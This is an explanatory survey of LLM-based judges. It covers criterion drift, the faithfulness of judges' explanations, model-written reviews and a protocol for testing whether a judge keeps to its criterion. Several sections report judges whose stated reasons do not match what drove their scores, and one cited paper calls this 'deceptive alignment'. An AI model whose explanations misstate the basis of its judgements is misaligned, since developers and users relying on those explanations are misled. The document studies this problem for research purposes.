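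Another drawback of separate calls is that the judge isn't shown where one criterion ends and the next begins. A joint judge given the definitions of fluency, coherence and relevance can count a repeated phrase only once, but three separate calls may each take off a point for it. Sometimes the user wants a flaw counted more than once, as in the role-play rubric, where certain out-of-character reactions count under two criteria. A user who wants each flaw counted only once has to write the boundary into the definitions, for example by stating under fluency that repetition belongs to relevance.

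## What judges write in their explanations

A judge that scores fluency in a separate call can still justify the score by citing a factual error. It can also explain the score in terms of fluency when a factual error lowered it. Readers therefore need to know whether an explanation keeps to the criterion, whether the judge had evidence for its claims, and whether its stated reasons determined the score.

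An explanation can keep to the criterion without accurately describing how the judge scored, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a judge might write that it took two points off the fluency score of a summary about a manhole incident because the summary misreports what happened. That judge has strayed from the criterion, but it may have described its scoring accurately.

Readers can check an explanation's scope and evidence against the criterion and the material the judge received, but this comparison doesn't show whether the stated reasons led to the score. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) distinguish plausibility, or whether people find an explanation convincing, from faithfulness, or whether it accurately reflects how the judge reached its score. They note that evaluations of explanations usually rely on human judgements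 of plausibility.

A plausible explanation can still help show how a judge understands its criterion. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with people's ratings of how faithful interpretations were to a speaker's words. The judge gave low scores to some inferences that people accepted, often with the explanation that information was "not explicitly stated". It also gave top scores to interpretations that did little more than repeat the original topic. The judge interpreted faithfulness more narrowly and literally than people did, which a clearer definition in the prompt might have prevented.

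### Removing a complaint and scoring again

Terentowicz and colleagues tested faithfulness by changing a judge's explanation and having the judge produce the score again. In the format they used, from *OpeNLGauge* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025), the judge lists the errors it finds, each with a quotation, a comment and a severity from 1 to 5, and then gives an overall score. In one example, the judge evaluates the conciseness of an answer about a character's mission in a story. It quotes the opening words, "According to the summary provided", and comments that the answer could state the mission without them.

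Because models are known to confuse criteria, Kartáč and colleagues tell the judge to evaluate only the criterion it was given and to justify any score below the maximum with at least one error. But if a false fact leads the judge to lower a fluency score, the second rule requires it to cite a fluency error, so its explanation may look on topic even though the false fact affected the score.

In the notation of Terentowicz and colleagues, the judge M produces a score s from the source x, the text y, the criterion c and its own list of errors:

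s ~ M(s | x, y, c, {(tᵢ, eᵢ, aᵢ)})

Here tᵢ is the quotation, eᵢ is the comment, and aᵢ is the severity. The researchers kept x, y and c the same, changed the list, and had the judge generate the score again. If the listed errors determine the score, removing some of them should usually raise it. The researchers also added a "critical error" that covered the entire text, had the maximum severity, and was described as completely compromising the text's quality on the criterion.

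Three open models judged stories (HANNA) and news summaries (SummEval and QAGS). The table shows how often the score changed.

| Texts | Judge | One error removed | Two errors removed | Critical error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA | Nemotron 70B | 6% | 7% | 19% |
| HANNA | Gemma 2 27B | 28% | 51% | 22% |
| HANNA | Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% | 10% | 44% |
| SummEval | Nemotron 70B | 22% | 41% | 66% |
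| SummEval | Gemma 2 27B | 49% | 30% | 71% |
| SummEval | Qwen 2.5 72B | 29% | 37% | 50% |
| QAGS | Nemotron 70B | 37% | 36% | 51% |
| QAGS | Gemma 2 27B | 35% | 80% | 47% |
| QAGS | Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 50% | 24% |

Terentowicz and colleagues examined Nemotron's factual correctness scores for SummEval summaries in which it had listed two, three or four errors. Removing all but one of the listed errors changed only 32% to 37% of the scores. Removing errors lowered the score in typically 1% to 3% of cases, but in up to 18% for some combinations of judge and criterion. Rewriting comments to sound harsher or milder also affected the judges more than changing the severity number.

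Some scores may have stayed the same for good reason. The source and the text were still in the prompt, so a judge could notice a deleted error again and count it. The critical error described no actual flaw, so a careful judge might well ignore it. A five-point scale also hides small changes in judgment. These reasons don't fully explain why a score would fall after a complaint was removed, or why a milder description of the errors lowered about a tenth of Nemotron's top scores in the same analysis.

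If a judge lists a factual error while scoring fluency, deleting that remark and generating the score again may not change the score, because the error is still in the summary. The remark also doesn't prove that the error lowered the score, since many of the errors listed in Terentowicz and colleagues' experiment had no visible effect on it. Applying their results to off-criterion remarks is an inference, because the errors they removed were supposed to be about the criterion. To find out whether the factual error affected the fluency score, a researcher has to correct it in the summary.

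The problem disappears if software calculates the score from the list. Terentowicz and colleagues mention an older system, TIGERScore, that adds up the penalties for the errors it finds. In that sense its explanations are completely faithful to its scores, though the scores agree less well with human ratings. In such a system, an off-criterion complaint always lowers the score, and deleting it always restores the lost points.

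### Changing the labels on the texts

Another way to test an explanation is to change something irrelevant to the quality of the texts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a language model write two paraphrases of the same content, then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarising program. Five small open models judged which was better, sometimes without labels, sometimes with the labels swapped, and sometimes with the wrong labels first and the correct ones afterwards.

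Judges that gave a direct verdict with a short explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases when the correct labels replaced the wrong ones, although the summaries stayed the same. If a judge's explanation for its new verdict cited a summary's accuracy or completeness, that quality couldn't have caused the change.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed substantially when the verdict didn't, but their measurements are hard to interpret. They define the difference between two explanations as

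δ = (1 − cos) / 2

where cos is the cosine similarity of numerical representations of the two explanations. The reported differences of about 0.75 to 0.81 would require a cosine of −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. In a separate test with padded summaries, the same measure gave values between 0.14 and 0.18 for direct verdicts.

A second measure scores an explanation 1 if its wording is closer to a description of the label that the swap favours, and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label. Mistral-7B had the highest average, about 0.43, but explanations unrelated to the labels could average 0.5. Interpreting these averages requires the same measurement for explanations written without labels.

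The researchers tried two remedies. In one, the judge had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing. In the other, called Proof-Before-Preference, it first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. With the notes fixed, verdicts changed in only 5% to 22% of cases after the labels were corrected. This may be partly because the procedure produced far more ties, which were the right answer for paraphrases. Asking the judge to consider the criteria hardly helped, and made things worse when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Between 48% and 70% of the explanations then matched the misleading impression created by the padding, compared with 30% to 55% for direct verdicts and 15% to 26% with fixed notes. The study has no confidence intervals and used a single run for each condition,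 so small differences between judges mean little.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons

Developers usually check a judge by counting how often its verdict matches a person's. This count doesn't show whether the judge found the decisive flaw or chose correctly by luck. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what they call rationale consistency, which is how many of the reasons people gave also appeared in a model's explanation.

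The data came from HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences between pairs of answers, with written reasons. Wang and colleagues sampled 250 cases from each of four areas, including code and general conversation. GPT-5 divided each expert's comments into separate, specific reasons and dropped vague ones, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven reasons. Each judge had to list its own reasons, and another model matched them with the expert's, using each reason at most once. The result is

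RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / |Rₖ|

where |Rₖ| is the number of human reasons in case k and Sₖ is the best total score from matching. If the expert gave four reasons and the judge found three of them, the case scores 0.75.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred the second answer because the first left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, although the second omitted the requested idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second answer. o3 counted characters, noticed the missing name and acknowledged the second answer's omission, scoring 3 out of 4. o3-mini praised the clear labels and the heading "Under 100 Characters" but didn't check whether the advertisements met the limit, even though the prompt contained the text it needed to do so. It matched none of the expert's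 reasons.

In a test of 19 models, o3-mini agreed with the experts' choices about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that hides its aims, but this test doesn't show any intention to deceive.

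The score measures how many of the expert's reasons the model also gave, so a score of 0.4 also doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons were bad. A reason the expert didn't give, whether valid, irrelevant or unsupported, can lower the score only by taking up space in the model's list. If the list has five entries and the expert gave seven reasons, a perfect score is impossible. Scoring a second expert on the same cases would show how much of the gap comes from ordinary disagreement. The experts were stating an overall preference, so a reason about tone or formatting could be in scope.

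The measurement seems fairly stable. Replacing the model that matched the reasons hardly changed the scores (R² = 0.983), and the judges' ranking was similar on 207 creative-writing cases that other people had annotated. Training a judge with rewards for both the right verdict and matching reasons raised its rationale consistency from 25% to 37%, while rewarding only the verdict lowered it.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted a known error in one of two answers, such as a fabricated fact or a missing qualification, so that their test didn't depend on what an expert happened to mention. They then checked whether a judge that chose correctly had also identified the relevant difference. On a set of difficult cases, the share of correct verdicts with a supporting explanation ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The confidence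 intervals are very wide (11% to 78% for Gemini), so these figures can't rank the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the explanations and agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of a sample of 120, but the annotator could see the model's labels. Whenever they disagreed, Sonnet had rejected an explanation that the annotator accepted, mostly in cases about missing information.

### Explanations that fit the verdict

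An explanation can also contradict its verdict, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained why a medical answer failed a criterion and then marked the criterion as met. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the answer, criterion, explanation and verdict, and decided whether the explanation logically supported the verdict. A judge's critique-verdict consistency is the share of cases that passed this check.

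Zhang and colleagues tested two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, in eight settings that varied the judge, the subject area and the model whose answers were judged. In seven of the eight, consistency was higher when the judge wrote its verdict before its explanation. Consistency was also higher in seven of the eight with true-or-false verdicts than with ratings from 0 to 10. Judging all the criteria in one call substantially lowered consistency for the small Qwen judge but had mixed effects for the larger GPT-OSS judge.

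The result for order shows why an explanation can be consistent with a verdict without being faithful. A judge that has already written "false" can easily write an explanation that fits, but that explanation can't have influenced the verdict. High consistency may only mean that the judge is good at justifying whatever verdict it gave. Low consistency is more informative, because when a verdict and its explanation conflict, at least one of them must be wrong.

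Putting the verdict first could still be sensible, since it gave the most accurate verdicts in five of the eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate explanation written first can mislead a weak judge. An off-criterion remark might do the same, and giving the score first prevents that. However, the flaw that prompted the remark can still influence the score, as flaws did in the experiments that altered the text.

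### Peer reviews written by models

Outside experiments, researchers have studied explanations mostly in the form of reviews, which seldom have a single criterion. A journal reviewer is supposed to raise anything that matters in a paper, so a remark about the writing is in scope even if the reviewer's main concern is the statistics. Studies of reviews can therefore show how often models make false or poorly supported criticisms, but they are less useful for measuring how often models stray from a narrow criterion. No known study of model-written reviews counts off-criterion remarks directly.

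*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest expert study of individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether each correct one was significant, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could open the supplementary files and code as well as the paper.

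GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8 and so had more room for minor points.

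The scientists' written comments come closest to a count of remarks outside the proper scope. Kim and colleagues grouped 46 comments under a code for criticisms that were too harsh, out of scope or unrealistic. This code doesn't separate criticisms on the wrong subject from other faults, such as demands for impossible experiments. Another code, with 37 comments, covers cases where the AI reviewer said something was missing that was in the paper. These reviewers had the whole text but lost track of it. The researchers list poor handling of long papers and multiple files among the main causes of incorrect criticisms.

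Other studies describe what models write about without judging each claim. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) draws on reviews of more than 11,000 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, to compare human reviews with ones that models generated from the papers. It classifies each weakness by the kind of knowledge it concerns and how the reviewer argues for it, and each question by its depth and purpose. People more often raised problems with a paper's scientific framing, while models gave more explicit arguments and more integrated explanations. A prompt that emphasised the concerns of expert reviewers, tested on 600 papers, narrowed some differences but mainly strengthened the models' existing habits.

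Li and Xiao (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, measured how specific LLM and human reviews were, using 1,683 papers and 6,495 expert reviews. In the sections on weaknesses, GPT-4o named 59.42% fewer entities, such as particular methods or concepts, than human reviewers did. From good papers to weak ones, the amount of such content rose by 50% in human reviews but only 5.7% in GPT-4o's. Such a small increase may mean that GPT-4o relies on stock complaints. But counting entities can't show whether a complaint is true, and GPT-4o is an old model.

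Claims about novelty are an obvious place to look for missing evidence. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that models remain limited at assessing novelty even with special prompts or training. That work concerns the quality of the assessments, not the evidence behind them, since a model could guess correctly. None of these studies measured how often a model called a paper unoriginal, redundant or copied with nothing to compare it to. Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers could quote outside references, so some of their claims about earlier work may have had support.

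Parts of a suitable coding scheme already exist. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, describes ReviewCritique, a 2024 dataset of review sentences labelled with 23 types of error, including "Unstated Statement" and "Missing Reference". It also describes a 2025 framework by Shin and colleagues that labels the part of a paper each remark targets and the aspect it addresses, then compares what human and model reviews emphasize. If researchers asked models to review only one aspect, the aspect labels would show which remarks strayed from it.

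People would probably have to do much of that labelling. Kim and colleagues built an automatic test from their experts' ratings, and the best of three newer models they report, Claude Opus 4.7, reached an F1 of only 50.5%. F1 combines the share of target cases a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. Yang and colleagues also cite a study in which language models agreed only moderately with experts about which review points had false premises.

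### Code reviews and feedback to students

Code review is a narrower task, because the reviewer comments on a particular change to a program. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments with those of human reviewers and examined the ones that had no human counterpart. Of the 269 comments the researchers classified, 115 were meaningful, 68 were not, and 86 were generic. Most of the generic comments were requests for the developer to double-check the change or consider whether more changes were needed.

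One of the comments without merit concerned a developer who had replaced a general log message about "autoscaling" with two specific ones, for scaling up and scaling down. ChatGPT called the new messages superfluous and warned that they could produce duplicates, but they were in separate branches of the program, so only one could run at a time. As with the essay in the grading test, the model had the text it needed to check for repetition but still got the answer wrong.

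In the 2024 paper on CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code, people had already checked the model's critiques for invented problems and nitpicks. A remark can be off-criterion without being either of these. In a review meant to cover only security, for example, a comment about a confusing variable name is off-criterion even if it is accurate and useful.

Human comments aren't a simple standard for what belongs in a code review. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) examined mismatches between code changes and people's comments on them. Fourteen comments referred to lines of the file outside the displayed change. The human reviewer could open the file, but a model that sees only the change would have no evidence for the same comment. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) compared 4,486 comments by AI tools with 1,166 by people in 51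 software projects, based on whether developers acted on them. Developers may act on a useful remark that nobody asked for, so this doesn't measure whether comments stay within the scope of the review either.

Studies of feedback on student writing also tend to measure the general quality of the feedback. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) covers more than 20,000 drafts by learners of English. Teachers largely approved of the model's corrections, with average ratings between 4 and 5, and students gave more likes than dislikes. But students didn't reliably like the comments that teachers rated highly, and agreement between teachers was sometimes low. *FeedEval* (2026) scores feedback on specificity, helpfulness and validity. A comment on spelling could score well on all three even if the teacher had asked only about the argument.

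Some evaluation tasks include novelty in the criterion, so a remark about it is in scope. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave feedback on 103 project proposals from a postgraduate data science course. The rubric had five aspects, including novelty or creativity, and the researchers compared the models' feedback with the instructor's. However, an instructor who has read last year's proposals has evidence about novelty that the model lacks.

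The prompt in *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025) comes much closer to testing whether a model keeps to the criterion. It told GPT-4o to comment on physics essays in no more than 100 words, focusing only on the physics and not mentioning grammar or sentence structure. The share of responses that mentioned grammar anyway would directly measure how often GPT-4o went outside the physics criterion. The prompt also asked for useful feedback but forbade "complements or critiques", so a model that pointed out a mistake in the physics would have kept to the criterion but broken the instructions.

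## Why models add criteria, and when users want them to

A model told to comment only on the physics of an essay has to leave out much of what it could otherwise say. Researchers and users have suggested several reasons why models don't always do this. Few of these have been tested with an intervention, which is an experiment that changes only the suspected cause.

| Suspected cause | Closest evidence | Status |
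|---|---|---|
| Training on preferences between whole answers | Released models compared before and after such training | Not tested in isolation |
| Stock phrases learned from reviews | Uniform criticisms in model-written reviews | Conjecture |
| Prompts that ask for several reasons | Judges that report flaws in flawless texts | Conjecture |
| Vague instructions | An experiment that supplied a missing rule | Tested, on a related fault |
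| Conflicting instructions | Single cases | Conjecture |
| Features that usually occur together | Correlations between human ratings | Conjecture |

### Training on whole answers

Chatbots learn partly from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer and scores the chatbot's answers during further training. Each choice is usually a single overall verdict, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an informal argument for why such a verdict reveals little about any one criterion. The overall gap between two answers can be written as

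overall gap = αₘΔₘ + Zₘ

where Δₘ is the gap on criterion m, αₘ is the weight of that criterion, and Zₘ is the contribution of all the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that answer A is 2 points more fluent than answer B, that fluency has a weight of 0.2, and that everything else favours B by 1 point. The overall gap is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so people choose B. A model that learns only from that choice has no way of knowing that A was more fluent.

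This explains why overall preferences are a poor way to teach single criteria, but it doesn't show that training on them makes a judge worse at applying one. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring that. It tested models as judges of answers to questions about images. People and models both compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, and for most pairs the people preferred one answer on some criteria and the other on the rest. Three of the models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other developers had trained further as judges, mainly on overall preferences.

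| Judge | Verdict varied with the criterion, open-ended | Both verdicts right, open-ended | Verdict varied with the criterion, reasoning | Both verdicts right, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 36.1% | 17.3% | 66.1% | 25.6% |
| R1-Reward | 45.6% | 20.4% | 62.4% | 24.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 39.3% | 18.0% | 49.5% | 16.4% |
| UnifiedReward | 16.5% | 8.4% | 22.0% | 13.2% |

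The table covers only pairs of answers on which people's preferences were split. "Both verdicts right" is the share of conflicting criteria pairs for which the judge agreed with people on both criteria. Random guessing would score 25%. UnifiedReward chose the same answer on every criterion for 83.5% of the open-ended pairs, as a judge with one general preference would. But R1-Reward became more flexible on open-ended questions, and all three judges got better at evaluating how well an answer used the image.

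Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on overall verdicts doesn't carry over to specific criteria. The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the three judges also differ from the original model in their training methods and data. Models trained for accuracy on reasoning tasks, with no preferences between answers, also became less sensitive to such conflicts, so any narrow training might have this effect. The judges in the table are small models from 2025, and judges of plain text may behave differently.

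A more direct test would compare a model before and after all the training that turns it into an assistant. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports trying this with a pair of 12-billion-parameter models. The attempt failed because the model without that training couldn't judge at all; its scores didn't reliably rank real texts above scrambled ones in any of three tasks. At least at that size, the training suspected of causing the fault also makes the model usable as a judge.

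Work on reward models offers some indirect support. *RewardAnything* (2025) reports that existing reward models adapt poorly to new principles, but that a model trained to follow written principles could apply new ones without retraining. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations covering a set of known biases, and the researchers looked for the cause in the training data. Neither result measures how often a judge strays from a single named criterion.

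*JudgeProfile* (2026) recommends that developers specify during training which attributes a judge should prioritise. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes one way to prepare suitable data, by discarding pairs of answers that differ much less on the stated criterion than in overall quality. Training one judge on the filtered pairs and another on the unfiltered pairs, then testing both on single criteria, would come close to the missing intervention.

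### Stock phrases and requests for reasons

The grading test's author guessed that the model's remark about redundancy was a stock phrase. This is plausible because models are trained on many reviews and teachers' comments, which contain many such phrases. Li and Xiao's finding that GPT-4o's criticisms varied little between good papers and weak ones fits the guess. No known study has tested it, for example by removing reviews from a model's training data and counting the remarks again.

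A prompt can also ask for more reasons than the criterion provides, as the request for three to six bullet points did in the grading test. The judge then has to repeat itself, split one reason into several or look outside the criterion. In the role-play experiments in *Curse of Knowledge*, judges reported a flaw or two in flawless dialogues, which suggests that models tend to find something when asked to look. A researcher could easily test this directly by asking for one reason or five about the same texts and counting the off-criterion remarks, but no known study has done so.

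### Missing and conflicting instructions

Researchers have tested vague instructions by intervention, but they measured a slightly different fault. A rubric may list several criteria without ranking them by importance, so the judge has to set its own priorities to pick a winner.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate this with two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. Each passes two of the rubric's four criteria. If the weights are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and if the weights are reversed it loses by the same margin. A rubric supports a winner only if the sum

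w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

has the same sign for every set of weights that the rubric allows. Here x is the difference between the answers on each criterion, w is that criterion's weight, and d is the number of criteria.

In the main test, GPT-6.1-sol compared 200 pairs of answers on which the criteria conflicted, with each pair shown in both orders. When the prompt didn't say how to handle conflicts, the model named a winner in 176 of the 400 comparisons, and in 119 of these it didn't state the priority behind its choice. When the prompt said that a winner must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none, the model never named a winner for these pairs. It handled all the pairs without a conflict correctly under both prompts, so it hadn't simply stopped choosing.

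The rule may not explain all of the improvement, because the output format changed at the same time. Ranking the listed criteria without permission also differs from adding an unlisted one. Still, the experiment shows that a current model will fill a gap in its instructions, often without mentioning it.

A clear rule doesn't always stop models from adding criteria. Pan and colleagues gave six smaller models the correct result on each criterion, with no text to read, and told them not to choose the answer that won on more criteria. Depending on the model, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had won on more criteria. In a similar test, three models that reasoned before answering, two of them from the original six, broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements.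 This suggests that weaker judges add criteria partly because they fail to follow instructions.

A model that follows the rule may still miss the conflict. GPT-6.1-sol compared pairs of real chatbot answers where four people had agreed that each answer was better on at least one criterion. It named a winner in 16 of 45 comparisons despite the explicit rule. In those 16, its own scores showed no conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly to them. Either a halo effect or ordinary disagreement with the four people would produce this pattern.

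Conflicting instructions could also explain several of the stray remarks in the grading test, but nobody has repeated the test without the conflict.

### Features that occur together

Well-organised texts are often fluent and accurate too, so a model trained mostly on such texts would have little need to separate the features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes, but does not show, that reward models similarly learn to respond to features such as length and formatting because these accompany the answers people prefer. Hu and colleagues' experiment showed that GPT-3.5 confused accuracy with grammar, but it did not show where the model learned to do so. To find out, researchers would have to train judges on texts in which accuracy and grammar vary independently.

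### Criteria that models write themselves

Asking a model to write the criteria makes it easier to see which ones it treats as relevant by default. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, gave GPT-3.5 a task description with one example and asked it how to evaluate the task. Three researchers experienced in text generation then approved, amended or deleted each criterion and added any that were missing.

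| Task | Approved | Needed improvement | Deleted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers for a five-year-old | 56.5% | 8.3% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Short stories | 54.8% | 9.7% | 32.3% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics word problems | 25.0% | 0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 252 everyday instructions | 16.2% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 0.6% |

One everyday instruction was to describe period dramas briefly. GPT-3.5 proposed coherence, accuracy, language, creativity and tone. The experts approved coherence, revised accuracy, deleted the other three and added conciseness, which the instruction had asked for. The paper calls the overall departure from the experts slight, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that they deleted nearly four in five criteria for everyday instructions.

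But the prompt had asked for a "clear and comprehensive list" that included general criteria. GPT-3.5 followed that instruction when it listed tone and creativity, so the deletions may reflect the prompt as much as the model's tendencies.

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to write rubrics for four datasets. When the models saw no examples, 40% to 80% of each model's distinct criteria for SummEval's summaries matched one in the human rubric. Each model had only five or six criteria, so a single mismatch changes its percentage a lot. The models also had more trouble applying criteria that depended on facts. When they used the human rubrics, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 on two sets of chatbot conversations, but below 0.3 on biomedical summaries.

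Models therefore seem better at writing plausible criteria than at picking the ones a task needs. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) similarly attributes the limits of model-written rubrics to ranking the candidate criteria rather than generating them.

### Requirements that users leave out

A model would often be less useful if it considered only what the user mentioned. Someone who asks for help with an academic talk probably wants the talk to focus on the big questions, even if they don't say so. In *EVALAGENT*, Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025) call this an implicit criterion, one that the user didn't state but that is specific to the request and desirable to meet.

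Their system looks for such criteria in advice written by people. A language model turns the request into search queries, such as one about the main parts of an academic talk. It then selects web pages that look expert and relevant, extracts their advice, and rewrites the advice as criteria for that request, ranked by relevance.

People rated each criterion's usefulness from 1 to 3 and marked whether it was obvious from the request. Criteria taken from the request averaged 2.94 for usefulness, compared with 2.46 for criteria from the web. The raters found 96% of the request criteria obvious and 58% of the web criteria. Unstated requirements were therefore generally useful, though less so than stated ones. GPT-4o's first drafts met 79% of the request criteria and 57% of the web criteria.

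Adding the web criteria to a model's own list also made the list cover more of the criteria that people had written themselves. The combined list covered 74% of them on average, compared with 69% and 68% for two model-only lists of about the same length. GPT-4o-mini judged coverage, sometimes loosely. For example, it counted criteria about outdoor and cultural activities as covering a demand for a complete, detailed answer.

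*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether AI agents meet unstated requirements when they act for a user. Its 205 scenarios are set on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. The agent has to connect the AirPods, turn on mono audio so that each earbud plays the whole recording, and centre the volume balance, which is set to one side. It can discover both audio settings but isn't told to check them.

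GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario. The agents often acted without first looking for relevant information, or turned on the main feature and missed a setting it depended on. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the 48.3% isn't an estimate of how often agents succeed in ordinary use. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, and newer models have since replaced the best of them.

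Both studies concern people who ask for a piece of work without stating everything that would make it good. A user who asks for a judgement of structure alone has deliberately left other features out, so the model shouldn't infer that they want those features considered. An agent scores well in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test by looking beyond the literal request, but a judge that lets other features affect its score has made a mistake. Training a model to fill in unstated requirements could conceivably make it worse at judging one feature alone, though neither study tested this.

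### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should interpret requests. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the user's deeper goals and unstated standards. In one of the constitution's examples, a user wants a bug fixed. Claude should point out other bugs it notices, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work, but it shouldn't necessarily fix them.

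In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells its models to respect the intent of an instruction as well as its wording, to address implied wishes without overstepping, and to speak up if a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals.

Both companies thus distinguish between mentioning a problem and acting on it. For a judge, the equivalent of fixing an extra bug is changing the score because of a feature the user didn't ask about.

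### A dangerous dose in a well-organised leaflet

Suppose a clinic asks a model to rate only the structure of a patient leaflet, from 1 to 5. The leaflet is about methotrexate, a drug that people with arthritis normally take once a week. It has clear headings in a sensible order, so its structure deserves a 5. But under "How to take your tablets" it tells patients to take their dose every day, a mistake that can be fatal.

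The judge could give the leaflet a 5 for structure without mentioning the dosing error. The clinic asked for exactly this, and the score remains comparable with those of other leaflets. A pharmacist may be checking the medical content separately. Occasional warnings could even do harm if staff come to assume that a leaflet without one has passed a safety check, which the judge was never asked to perform. But the clinic still cares whether the leaflet is safe, even though it asked only about structure. If the pharmacist also misses the error, it could harm a patient, which is far worse than an unwanted sentence in the evaluation.

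Lowering the structure score to 2 has one advantage. If a program reads only the score and holds back any leaflet below 3, this one won't reach patients. But an editor can't tell from the score that the dose is wrong, and may rearrange the headings and resubmit the leaflet with the dose unchanged. The judge might also invent structural faults to explain the 2. The protection is unreliable too, because another judge might take off only one point for the same error and let the leaflet through.

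The judge could instead keep the 5 and add a note under a separate label:

> This is outside the requested criterion, but the leaflet tells patients to take methotrexate every day. For arthritis it is normally taken once a week. A pharmacist should check this before anyone uses the leaflet.

The editor now knows that the structure is good and the dose needs checking. The note relies on the model's memory, but only to question the leaflet, and a pharmacist can quickly confirm or correct the dose. The note also fits what Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models.

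A note has drawbacks too. It is useless if nobody reads it, and a prompt that accepts only a number leaves no room for it. The judge will sometimes be wrong, and staff who receive several false alarms may ignore the next real one. It is also unclear which problems the judge should leave out. A judge that mentions the dose might go on to mention a dull opening and a missing comma, and the clinic would again get a general review it didn't ask for.

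The separate note is still the best of these choices when the possible harm is serious and the judge can identify the sentence that could cause it, as with the dose but not the comma. Developers who need a numerical score can add an optional field for urgent problems and send anything in it to a person. If the format can't change, they should check the medical content separately, because a structure score, whether 5 or 2, doesn't show that the dose is wrong.

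## How to test whether a model stays within its criterion

A judge can report a problem in a separate note and still let that problem lower its score. A controlled test can show whether this happens. The protocol below is for a judge that rates the fluency of news summaries from 1 to 5 and explains each rating. It combines designs from several published experiments, and nobody has validated the combination. The figures for this judge are invented.

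### Preparing the summaries

Before collecting scores, the researcher writes down what fluency covers. SummEval defines it as the quality of the individual sentences. That is a reasonable start, but the researcher still has to decide whether an odd but grammatical phrase such as "caught on a manhole cover" counts against fluency, and which criterion covers repetition.

The researcher also controls what evidence the judge receives. One condition includes the summary and the article, and the other includes only the summary. The prompt should include a "cannot assess" option.

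Each summary then needs four versions:

- the original
- a version with worse sentences and the same facts
- a version with wrong facts and equally good sentences
- a harmless rewrite, with the same facts and equally good sentences

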